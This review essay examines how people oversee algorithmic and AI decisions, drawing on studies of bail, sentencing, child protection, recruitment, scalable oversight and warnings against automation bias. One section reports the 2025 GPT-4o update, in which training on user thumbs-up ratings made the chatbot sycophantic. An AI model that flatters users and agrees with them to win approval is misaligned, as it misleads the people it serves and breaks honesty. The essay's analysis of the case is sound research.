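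Interviews with the artists suggested some reasons. One artist had rated two identical versions of a head 4 and 1 in the same round. He said his ratings depended on what he had seen before, that he tended to give one version in each round a terrible rating, and that he sometimes changed his goal partway through. The other artist gave a broken wheel a 5 because the screen showed it from the front and the damage was at the back. He also said it was frustrating to see flawed versions after a partly good one.

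The algorithm assumed that each artist had a fixed preference. When an artist rates identical versions differently, the algorithm learns to favour one group of settings over another that produces the same result. When the artist's goal changes, earlier ratings lead the algorithm towards the wrong settings. Likewise, if the bias *b* in the equation for anchored labels changed in every round, the model might never converge.

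Ou and colleagues attribute many of these problems to known biases, such as anchoring. But changing one's mind after seeing the options is a normal part of design, and only some of the examples are clearly mistakes. The study also had no comparison group, so the software may have caused some of the failures, perhaps because no combination of its settings could have produced what the artist wanted. Letting artists save earlier versions and compare them with new ones, one of the proposed remedies, would help whether the cause was bias or the software.

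### Judging answers that are usually right

Developers also use people's verdicts on a chatbot's answers to train it, and user ratings have already changed how at least one public chatbot behaves. Judging answers becomes harder as models surpass the people who judge them. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people who judged answers outside their own field. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more weight to, evidence that supports what one already believes.

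The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the AI chose the right one 75% of the time. The participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 crowd workers answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's original answer. That answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of these 72, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

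Half of the participants had first read two arguments written by the AI, one for each answer. They moved less towards the AI's original answer and were more often right when it was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Still, showing both sides may be useful where missing an AI's error is especially harmful.

People had much more time in the second experiment. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer written by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI's answer.

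| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Accept every AI answer | 75% |
| Read the AI's answer, then research it | 74% |
| The same, with the AI's suggestions about what to check | 73% |
| Research without the AI's answer | 73% |

The freelancers became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in the second wave of the experiment, when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people may have become more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

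That is a plausible case of confirmation bias, but misleading evidence could produce the same pattern. The questions were hard, and a website that misled GPT-4 might also mislead a person who had never seen its answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people who did and didn't see the AI's answer on the questions it got wrong. The unaided group was too small for a firm comparison, and its members' scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

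An earlier study by Bowman and others had been more encouraging, because people who consulted a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and his co-authors reanalysed its data on factual questions and found that participants who had longer conversations with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suggest that people mostly answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This is a sensible way to use expertise, but it works only where people can answer questions that the chatbot gets wrong.

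Both experiments used models from 2023, and today's are far more accurate. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of a model's errors and wrongly rejects 4% of its correct answers. With a model that is right 75% of the time, she raises accuracy to about 87%. With one that is right 95% of the time, she catches three errors in every hundred answers but rejects about four correct ones, so accuracy falls slightly. To keep raising accuracy as the model improves, she has to reject a smaller share of its correct answers, even if she still catches 60% of its errors.

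### People as a source of bias and a remedy

Developers nevertheless rely on people to remove bias from models. Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, examined 100 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that proposed ways to do this. They describe a paradox in which people can recognise a bias because they understand the context, but can also introduce one when they define the problem, collect or label the data, or design the model.

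Of the 100 papers, 72 proposed algorithms, such as ones that give more weight to under-represented groups during training. Another 16 offered principles or design guidelines, 5 step-by-step frameworks, and 7 tools or workflow changes. All but one of the 72 algorithm papers relied on experiments with data. Only 10 of the 100 papers used experiments with users, so researchers have tested few of these remedies on the people who would have to apply them. But the sample exaggerates this imbalance, because Hashky and Ragan left out most papers about human cognitive biases.

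Some of the tools let people intervene in the model itself. One shows which concepts a model associates with each category, so developers can spot false associations. Another lets users redirect the model's attention to the relevant part of an image. As in explanatory interactive learning, the result depends on whether the user knows what is relevant.

Other studies test ways to reduce the bias that annotators add. Hube and others asked crowd workers either to imagine how other people would label an item or to consider how their own opinions might affect their judgement, and repeated these reminders throughout the task. Both reminders significantly reduced the workers' bias. They concerned the worker's own opinions and appeared during labelling, unlike a general notice that AI can be biased.

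Two further papers combine labels from different sources. Thebault-Spieker and others suggest moderating political content by pooling the judgements of people with different political views. Song and others similarly suggest giving workers different tools for outlining objects in images, so that the errors typical of each tool partly cancel out. Developers could try the same with suggested labels. If five annotators see suggestions from five different models, a mistake made by only one model will sway only one vote, although a mistake that all five models share will still get through.

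## Studies of systems in use in courts, child protection, recruitment and chatbots

Most participants in the labelling experiments knew that their answers would not affect anyone's liberty or job. Courts, child protection agencies and recruitment firms keep records, often covering several years, of decisions that did have such consequences. Researchers who study these records can rarely choose who receives a recommendation, so they need other ways to separate its effect from everything else that influenced a decision.

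### How researchers infer bias from records

The simplest method is to compare the system's recommendations with the reviewers' final decisions, separately for each group. But the reviewers may have known something about the cases that the records omit, and the comparison doesn't show what they would have decided without a recommendation.

A natural experiment can help with that last problem. In a natural experiment, an event changes the recommendation in some cases but not others, for reasons unrelated to the people involved. Suppose a new law directs judges to release low-risk defendants, and their release rate rises from 30% to 50%. Over the same period, the rate for high-risk defendants, whom the law doesn't cover, rises from 10% to 15%. Something else, such as crowded jails, probably raised both rates by about 5 points, so researchers attribute the other 15 points to the law. This calculation,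 called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the law. A software fault or the random assignment of cases to judges can serve a similar purpose.

A change in the law still can't reveal what a detained defendant would have done if released, which is the selective labels problem.

### Bail in Kentucky

In Kentucky, elected judges set bail over the phone, usually within a few minutes. In 2011, a court officer first scored the defendant on twelve yes-or-no questions. Having another pending case, for example, added seven points. The officer could then tell the judge whether the score meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had been granting such "lenient bail" in only 32%. They could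 override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Officers calculated risk the same way throughout this period. After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, from a starting point of 31%.

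Part of this rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. Albright therefore also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Those just below it were 6.5 points more likely to get lenient bail before the law and 12.7 points more likely after it, an increase of 6.2 points. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk level, the recommendation itself accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points, a rise of 30% to 40% for these borderline cases.

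Albright argues that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only if she is lenient and something goes wrong. With a recommendation, she can share the blame with the legislature. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if judges simply respected the legislature's advice.

In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) also compared the effect by race. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had received lenient bail about equally often. The recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants had higher risk scores on average, so there would have been a gap of 3.3 points even if judges had always followed the recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so the judges' discretion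 added about 6 points.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges rather than from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 low-risk defendants, of whom 50 are Black in the first court and 400 in the second. The first judge starts granting lenient bail 20 percentage points more often to both groups, and the second 5 points more often. Across both courts, lenient bail rises by 14.2 points for white defendants and 6.7 for Black defendants, although an audit of either judge alone would show equal treatment.

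In Kentucky, judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges less political protection in racially mixed places. But the link is not statistically significant after adjusting for whether the county is rural, so it may partly reflect differences between urban and rural counties. The 2025 version of the paper leaves the race analysis out of its main text.

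A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports a smaller effect of the same law. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who were out of jail before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Albright's figure of 15 points, because some defendants who no longer had to pay for their release would have paid and been released anyway. The two analyses also use different methods.

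Kentucky's tool was not retrained on the judges' decisions during the study, and the state replaced it in July 2013. The records don't show what the officer and the judge discussed, so researchers can't tell whether a particular override came from a stereotype or from something the officer mentioned.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for judges to use when sentencing people for certain nonviolent felonies. The state hoped to send low-risk offenders to alternatives to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. According to the abstract of a lecture by Stevenson (2021), there was no net reduction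 in imprisonment either.

One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants. The tool gave them higher scores because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. These overrides are biased if the only goal is to predict reoffending, because they consistently depart from the score in one direction. But a sentence is also supposed to reflect how much the offender is to blame, and a judge who thinks a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old isn't making a prediction error. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes the judges' departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

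That defence doesn't apply to racial disparities. Albright cites the Virginia study as evidence that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. No accepted principle of sentencing would justify that difference.

The tool was a fixed worksheet of points, so judges' overrides didn't retrain it during the study. Sentencing records can show that judges favoured a group, but they are weak evidence of why. They also can't show whether someone sent to prison would have reoffended if given a community sentence instead.

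### Judges who override

Bail is a better test of whether overrides are mistakes, because judges have a narrower goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the law directs judges to release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests. The study covers the version of the city's recommendation tool that was in use from 2016 to early 2020. Judges overrode about 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and more than half of its recommendations to detain one.

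A lenient judge will see more misconduct simply because she releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80 the tool rated safest. The judge had detained some of those 80, so the outcomes for the detained defendants were missing.

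To estimate the missing outcomes, they relied on the city assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending the line suggests that a judge who released everyone would see misconduct in about 16%. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on assumptions about the people they detained.

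An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. But the other 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court can't identify its best judges by counting overrides. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

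The weaker judges were also more likely to overreact to a memorable case. After hearing one in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct among those they released. The low-risk defendants had nothing to do with that crime, so this is a clear example of a user adding bias to a system's results.

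These findings are strong evidence against assuming that an experienced professional's overrides will improve a decision. They are weaker evidence about what judges can learn from talking to a defendant, because the judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The measure of misconduct also includes arrests, so if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, a judge who rightly discounts a defendant's past arrests may look worse than she is.

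The city developed its tool with data on defendants whom judges had released, and has updated it several times. Judges' decisions can therefore affect later versions, because they determine whose outcomes the city observes. The study covers only one version, so it can't show how large this effect is.

### Child protection in Allegheny County

The best evidence that professionals can catch a model's errors comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to screen the report in for investigation by the county. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given workers a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records on the family to estimate how likely the child is to be removed from home later. For the highest scores, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

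For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared these with the scores the tool should have shown. Workers had changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

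This is impressive because it happened in ordinary work, where nobody had designed the errors to be noticeable. The workers knew what the caller had alleged, which the tool didn't take into account, and they could look at the family's history themselves. The Greek teachers also had the information they needed, but they corrected only about half of the error in a harsh mark. Call workers may have done better because they used the tool every day and a bad decision could endanger a child.

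The fault produced scores that clashed with what workers could see, so this case doesn't show that they would notice a bias they shared with the tool, such as a tendency to mistake poverty for neglect.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied bias more directly by analysing four years of the county's decisions and interviewing call workers. If the tool had made the decisions alone, the gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Workers said they judged the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations. For example, a family with a long history in county records can get a high score even if the new allegation is minor.

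The smaller gap doesn't prove that workers recognised the tool's racial bias. By the earlier arithmetic, reviewers who reversed about 28% of decisions at random, in both directions and in both groups, would also have reduced the gap from 20 to 9. But the study of wrong scores shows that these workers' overrides weren't random, and the interviews give a plausible account of what guided them. Whatever the cause, fewer Black families faced an investigation than if the county had followed the tool.

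The effect on accuracy is less clear. If a worker screens out a report, nobody investigates it, so the county may never learn whether the child was in danger. Removal from home is also an imperfect measure of danger, since it depends on later decisions by caseworkers and courts. The county has since rebuilt the tool. Screening decisions can influence new versions, because a family that nobody investigates is less likely to have a removal on record, but neither study measured this feedback.

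### Recruiters in Denmark and Ghana

At Jobindex, the Danish job portal, recruiters also ended up with a smaller gender disparity than the AI's top picks. Kaya and Bogers recorded each stage of the recruiters' work, which helps show where the difference arose. The figures are again women's rate divided by men's, so 1 means parity.

| Source of candidates | Viewed | Clicked | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
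| AI's list | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Recruiters' own search after using the list | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Recruiters' own search without using the list | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |

The ratio improved at every stage, whether the candidates came from the AI or from a search. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters choose more fairly when they look at candidates more closely. The first results may also have included many men who were a poor match, and recruiters may have dropped them for that reason. Randomly giving recruiters more time for some jobs would help separate these explanations.

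The disparity also existed within job categories, so it wasn't just a result of having many vacancies in male-dominated trades. Among candidates whose CVs Jobindex classed under electrical work, recruiters contacted women at 0.59 times the rate of men. They contacted women at a higher rate than men in only 13 of 87 job categories, and at a lower rate even in childcare and nursing.

Unlike Kentucky's judges, the recruiters differed very little. Only 2.7% of the variation in the gender ratio between jobs came from differences between recruiters. Kaya and Bogers think this may be because everyone used the same search engine. If so, changing the software would probably do more good than looking for a few biased recruiters.

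Recruiters who used the AI's list also chose more balanced groups of candidates over time. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters were learning the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's top picks became more balanced too, although nobody retrained the model during the 27 months. A change in the CV database could therefore explain part of the improvement.

The model had originally learned from candidates' responses when recruiters contacted them about a job, so recruiters' earlier choices could have influenced it. Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired, and 71% of the candidates recruiters contacted never replied.

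Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, ran an experiment within the recruitment process of a non-profit organisation in Ghana that hires graduates to teach in poor rural schools. Applicants write six short essays. The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications from 2023 to three methods of grading. The interviewers didn't know which method had been used.

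| Who graded the essays | Invited to interview | Received an offer | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| People who saw GPT-4's grades | 66% | 25% | 16% |
| GPT-4 alone | 93% | 39% | 26% |

The people who saw GPT-4's grades entered their own first. When the two differed, they overrode GPT-4 81% of the time, and their results weren't significantly better than those of people working alone. GPT-4 did well partly because it graded leniently and invited almost everyone. But among the 50 or so highest-ranked applicants from each method, those GPT-4 had graded were still more likely to receive an offer. This comparison of top applicants would matter more to an organisation with more expensive interviews.

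Detection software classed 45% of the applicants' essays as written by a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots. The grading rules didn't penalise LLM use, but evaluators became more sceptical of such essays as they graded more of them. When evaluators initially disagreed with GPT-4, they overrode it about 77% of the time for other essays and 7 to 9 percentage points more often for those classed as LLM-written.

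When people graded alone, applicants whose essays were all LLM-written received offers about as often as the other applicants (20% and 21%). When people saw GPT-4's grades, the other applicants were 13 percentage points more likely to get an offer. When GPT-4 graded alone, the applicants with LLM-written essays did slightly better, at roughly 43% against 37%. Seeing the grades therefore seems to have created a disparity against these applicants that neither people nor GPT-4 produced alone. This could happen if evaluators accepted GPT-4's generous grades for some applicants but not for others, which would be a form of selective adherence.

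Applicants who let a chatbot write their application seem to have been no less committed to the job than the others, though it was reasonable to suspect they were. GPT-4 sent nearly everyone in its group to interview, so that group provides a fairly good test of how LLM users do at that stage, and they did at least as well as the other applicants. Penalising LLM use may also favour people with connections, because applicants who had heard about the programme through personal contacts were less likely to use an LLM.

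GPT-4 worked only from written instructions and was not retrained on the evaluators' grades. The study ends when applicants accept or decline an offer, so it can't show who became a good teacher. It also didn't record evaluators' reasons for individual overrides. The 2023 version of GPT-4 it used is now far behind current models.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI used its users' reactions to train its chatbot, whereas reviewers' decisions in Denmark and Ghana didn't change the model during the studies. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

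During this kind of training, a developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. According to OpenAI, the update added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a new signal can do this. Suppose a frank answer has a main score of 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, but 60% of users would approve of the frank answer and 75% of the flattering one. Training on the main score alone would favour the frank answer. If the developer adds the approval rate to the main score, the frank answer totals 1.40 and the flattering one 1.45, so training now favours flattery. The bias comes from treating approval as a measure of quality, even if every user gave an honest opinion.

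The people who gave these ratings were ordinary users, so the episode isn't evidence that experts introduce bias. Some of OpenAI's expert testers were among the few who noticed a problem before the release. They said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. But the company's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

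OpenAI had a vague warning from its expert testers and no measurement that could confirm or refute it. This is a stronger criticism than saying, with hindsight, that the company should have listened to them. Testers may often feel uneasy about changes that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI didn't say how reliable such warnings had been. More data from the trial wouldn't have helped, since users who enjoy flattery will also rate it highly in a larger trial.

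OpenAI didn't publish how much weight the ratings had in training or what the update would have been like without them, so its account supports the claim that user feedback contributed to the problem but can't show how much. The ratings also came without reasons, so a thumbs-up may mean that an answer was correct, that it was kind, or that it told the user what she wanted to hear.

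## Trials of warnings, training and other safeguards

OpenAI ended the flattery by withdrawing the update. An organisation that wants to keep using an imperfect system can instead try to change how its reviewers treat the output. Researchers have tested five main kinds of safeguard, which differ in what a reviewer learns about the answer in front of her:

| Safeguard | Example | What the reviewer gains |
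|---|---|---|
| General notice | "AI can make mistakes" | A reason for caution about every answer |
| Stated error rate | "One recommendation in five is wrong" | The risk that an average answer is wrong |
| Case-specific signal | A red mark beside a doubtful diagnosis | A hint that this answer is riskier than most |
| Training course | Twenty hours on how chatbots work and fail | Ways to check the answer, if she uses them |
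| Cognitive forcing | She records her own answer before she sees the AI's | A second answer to compare it with |

Cognitive forcing is the name for any interface rule that makes people think before they accept advice.

Simple arithmetic shows what a general notice can achieve. Suppose a reviewer is right in a share *h* of cases when she works alone, and the AI is right in a share *q*. When they disagree, she takes the AI's answer a share *a* of the time, whichever of them is right. Then

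accuracy = (1 − *a*)*h* + *aq*

A notice that only makes her more sceptical lowers *a*, so her accuracy moves away from the AI's and towards what it would be if she worked alone. If she is right 95% of the time alone and the AI 80%, lowering *a* from 0.6 to 0.3 raises her accuracy from 86% to about 91%. If she is right only 60% of the time alone, the same notice lowers her accuracy from 72% to 66%. To do better than either she or the AI would alone, she has to accept its answers more often when they are right than when they are wrong, and a notice that looks the same on every screen doesn't help her do that.

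### Vicente and Matute's three experiments

The best evidence that warnings help comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), in which Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute simulated the diagnosis of an invented disease. Participants looked at images of tissue to decide whether a patient was ill, which depended only on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 images, and it was always wrong about one type, ten images in which the two colours were fairly close in number. This "bias" was a systematic error, not a disparity between groups of patients. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI, so the experiments also measured carry-over.

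In the first experiment, 175 university students were split into three groups before the task. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third got no figure. The true error rate was about 17%.

The second and third experiments tested a general warning on 198 and 243 people recruited online. Everyone read that diagnostic AI can help reduce human error. The warned groups also read that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment added a group that read the warning but never used the AI. The table gives the error rates for the type of image the AI got wrong.

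| Group | While the AI was on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told that 20% were wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: told that 80% were correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

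The warned groups made fewer errors in every comparison, but some of the paper's conclusions go further than its statistics support. Vicente and Matute advise developers to state the error rate rather than the accuracy, yet the students who read "20% wrong" and those who read "80% correct" did not differ significantly from each other. The advice relies on only the "20% wrong" group having done significantly better than the students given no figure, and then only in the second half of the assisted images. But two groups that hardly differ can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. The wording may well matter, but it would take a larger experiment to show that.

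The third experiment has a similar problem. After the AI was turned off, the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used it, but the unwarned group did. The paper treats this as evidence that the warning worked, although the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The second and third experiments used the same warning, so combining them gives a clearer answer. Weighted by group size, the error rate while the AI was on was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. After the AI was off, the rates were about 14% and 26%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference after the AI was off, but a more plausible one for the difference while it was on. People who had never used the AI made errors on 6% of these images in the last phase, so the warning seems to have removed more than half of the carry-over. It had much less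 effect while the AI was still giving advice. In the third experiment, warned participants made eight times as many errors in that phase as people without the AI.

The warning had almost no downside. In the first experiment, the groups made similar numbers of errors on the images where the AI was right, so the warned students weren't rejecting good advice. The formula would predict this for such an easy task. People could do it almost perfectly alone, so they were better than the AI and lost nothing by ignoring it. A hospital would seldom buy AI for work its staff find this easy, although Vicente and Matute point out that employers also use AI to save time or reduce staff.

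Knowing how often the AI failed did not protect people by itself. At the end of the first experiment, the students who had not been told the AI's error rate estimated it at 22%, closer to the truth than either other group's estimate. They had still followed the AI's wrong advice more often than the other groups. Being told the rate may have helped the other students by giving them a reason to check before they had seen any mistakes.

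In the unassisted phase, however, the warning had no reliable effect on how participants classified images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. In the second experiment, warned participants classified 59% of these images in the direction of the AI's error and unwarned participants 66%, a difference that could easily be chance. The first experiment found no reliable difference either. A warning may therefore stop people from repeating a mistake they can see but not from extending it to unclear cases.

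### More sceptical but no more accurate

Warnings have done less well when the task was harder. Vicente and Matute cite a 2023 experiment by Vered and others in which participants followed an AI's wrong recommendations even though they knew that its advice was not always correct and that they could contradict it. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, summarises two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that the researchers made steadily worse. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

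In a small experiment in Estonia, reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 students in their last year of school eight mathematical puzzles. Each puzzle came with a real ChatGPT answer, and four of the answers were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a short introduction.

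| | Longer text | Short introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected a correct answer | 37% | 19% |

The difference was statistically significant for correct answers but not for wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the students who read the longer text demanded more evidence before accepting an answer, so their criterion rose from about −0.5 to −0.2. Their sensitivity (*d′*), or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, seems to have fallen from about 0.7 to 0.4. With so few students, this fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the text made them better at spotting errors.

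Rejecting ChatGPT's wrong answers also helped the students little, because they usually couldn't solve the puzzles themselves. Of the 69 times they rejected a wrong answer, they found the right one only 22 times, or 32%. Guessing among the four options would have given them 25%.

The experiment may exaggerate the harm that the text did. Students who chose not to use ChatGPT's answer had to pick from a list that omitted it. The researchers therefore counted a student as wrongly rejecting good advice even if she only wanted to work out the puzzle herself and would have reached the same correct answer. The text encouraged careful use, so it may have led more students to try on their own.

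The experiment also doesn't rule out that such a text can reduce reliance on wrong answers. The published averages and spreads imply that the true effect could be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. On the other hand, Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the text. That makes sense when testing whether the information works, but many people skip such texts in practice, and an organisation has to include them when it assesses the effect.

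Other short texts have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of good advice. They also cite a study by Bo and others in which reminders to verify a language model's output reduced both kinds of mistake. In a third study they cite, Chiang and Yin cautioned people that a model does worse on data unlike its training data. This is more useful than a general caution because people can consider whether a case is unusual.

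Warnings can also change behaviour in ways that have no clear connection with errors. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, ran a classroom experiment with 252 school students. One of two versions of the software included a warning that its teaching agent might make mistakes, but the system behaved identically in both. The warned students asked for significantly more hints. They may have been checking their work more carefully, or they may have become less sure of themselves, since they responded to a warning about the software by asking it for more help. More hints would be a benefit only if the students also learned more or made fewer mistakes.

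A warning specifically about bias may do harm when the model is fair. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and others in which an explicit warning of bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. The warning influenced them more than what they could see of the model's performance. An employer that puts the same notice on every system would discourage staff from using the fair ones.

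### Physicians with twenty hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and others ran in Pakistan in 2025. It is a better test of educating professionals than a study that gave school students a four-minute text, because all 44 participants were physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

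Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and could also use the usual reference works. Half of the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing who had seen which version.

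The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76% of cases for physicians who received flawed advice, compared with about 91% for the others.

The average understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation. Only half of the cases came with flawed advice, so if the physicians did equally well on the rest, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice affected nobody else, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each flawed case. Letting physicians choose when to use the AI therefore protected those who ignored it, but didn't lead the others to use it safely.

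These results show that 20 hours of training is not enough to prevent the problem. They can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or 25. A trial could answer this by randomly assigning physicians to take the course before or after diagnosing the same cases.

The medical researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who found the same mistake in a textbook or heard it from a respected colleague might have lost as many points. In that case the trial would show that physicians use the information they receive, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the result.

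Researchers could test the objection by giving physicians identical flawed advice and randomly varying whether it was attributed to ChatGPT, a colleague or a reference work. If the label made no difference, the objection would be correct. Researchers would also need a group with no advice, because the trial compared only wrong advice with right advice. If physicians without advice scored 80%, then 5 of the 14 points between 85% and 71% would be a benefit that the physicians missed, and the other 9 would be harm from the errors.

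Other experiments suggest that the objection is at least partly right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find that participants deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert, and labelling a harsh mark as AI-generated made only a modest difference to the Greek teachers. If the source matters little, a course on chatbots' weaknesses addresses only part of the problem, and physicians also need a habit of checking any advice that could change a diagnosis.

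However, this objection doesn't reduce the risk. A widely used model can repeat one mistake to every physician with a similar case, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask him.

### Signals about individual answers

If trained physicians can't tell which recommendations to doubt, the software might be able to show them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of a follow-up trial, describes a two-part safeguard. Physicians see ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical datasets at the top of the panel and a coloured signal beside each recommendation.

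Three language models from different companies each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the colour of the signal. The signal is red if the average falls below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it lies between that level and 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. The registered plan was to enrol 50 physicians with at least ten hours of training and show the signals to half of them. As in the first trial, three of six recommendations contained planted errors.

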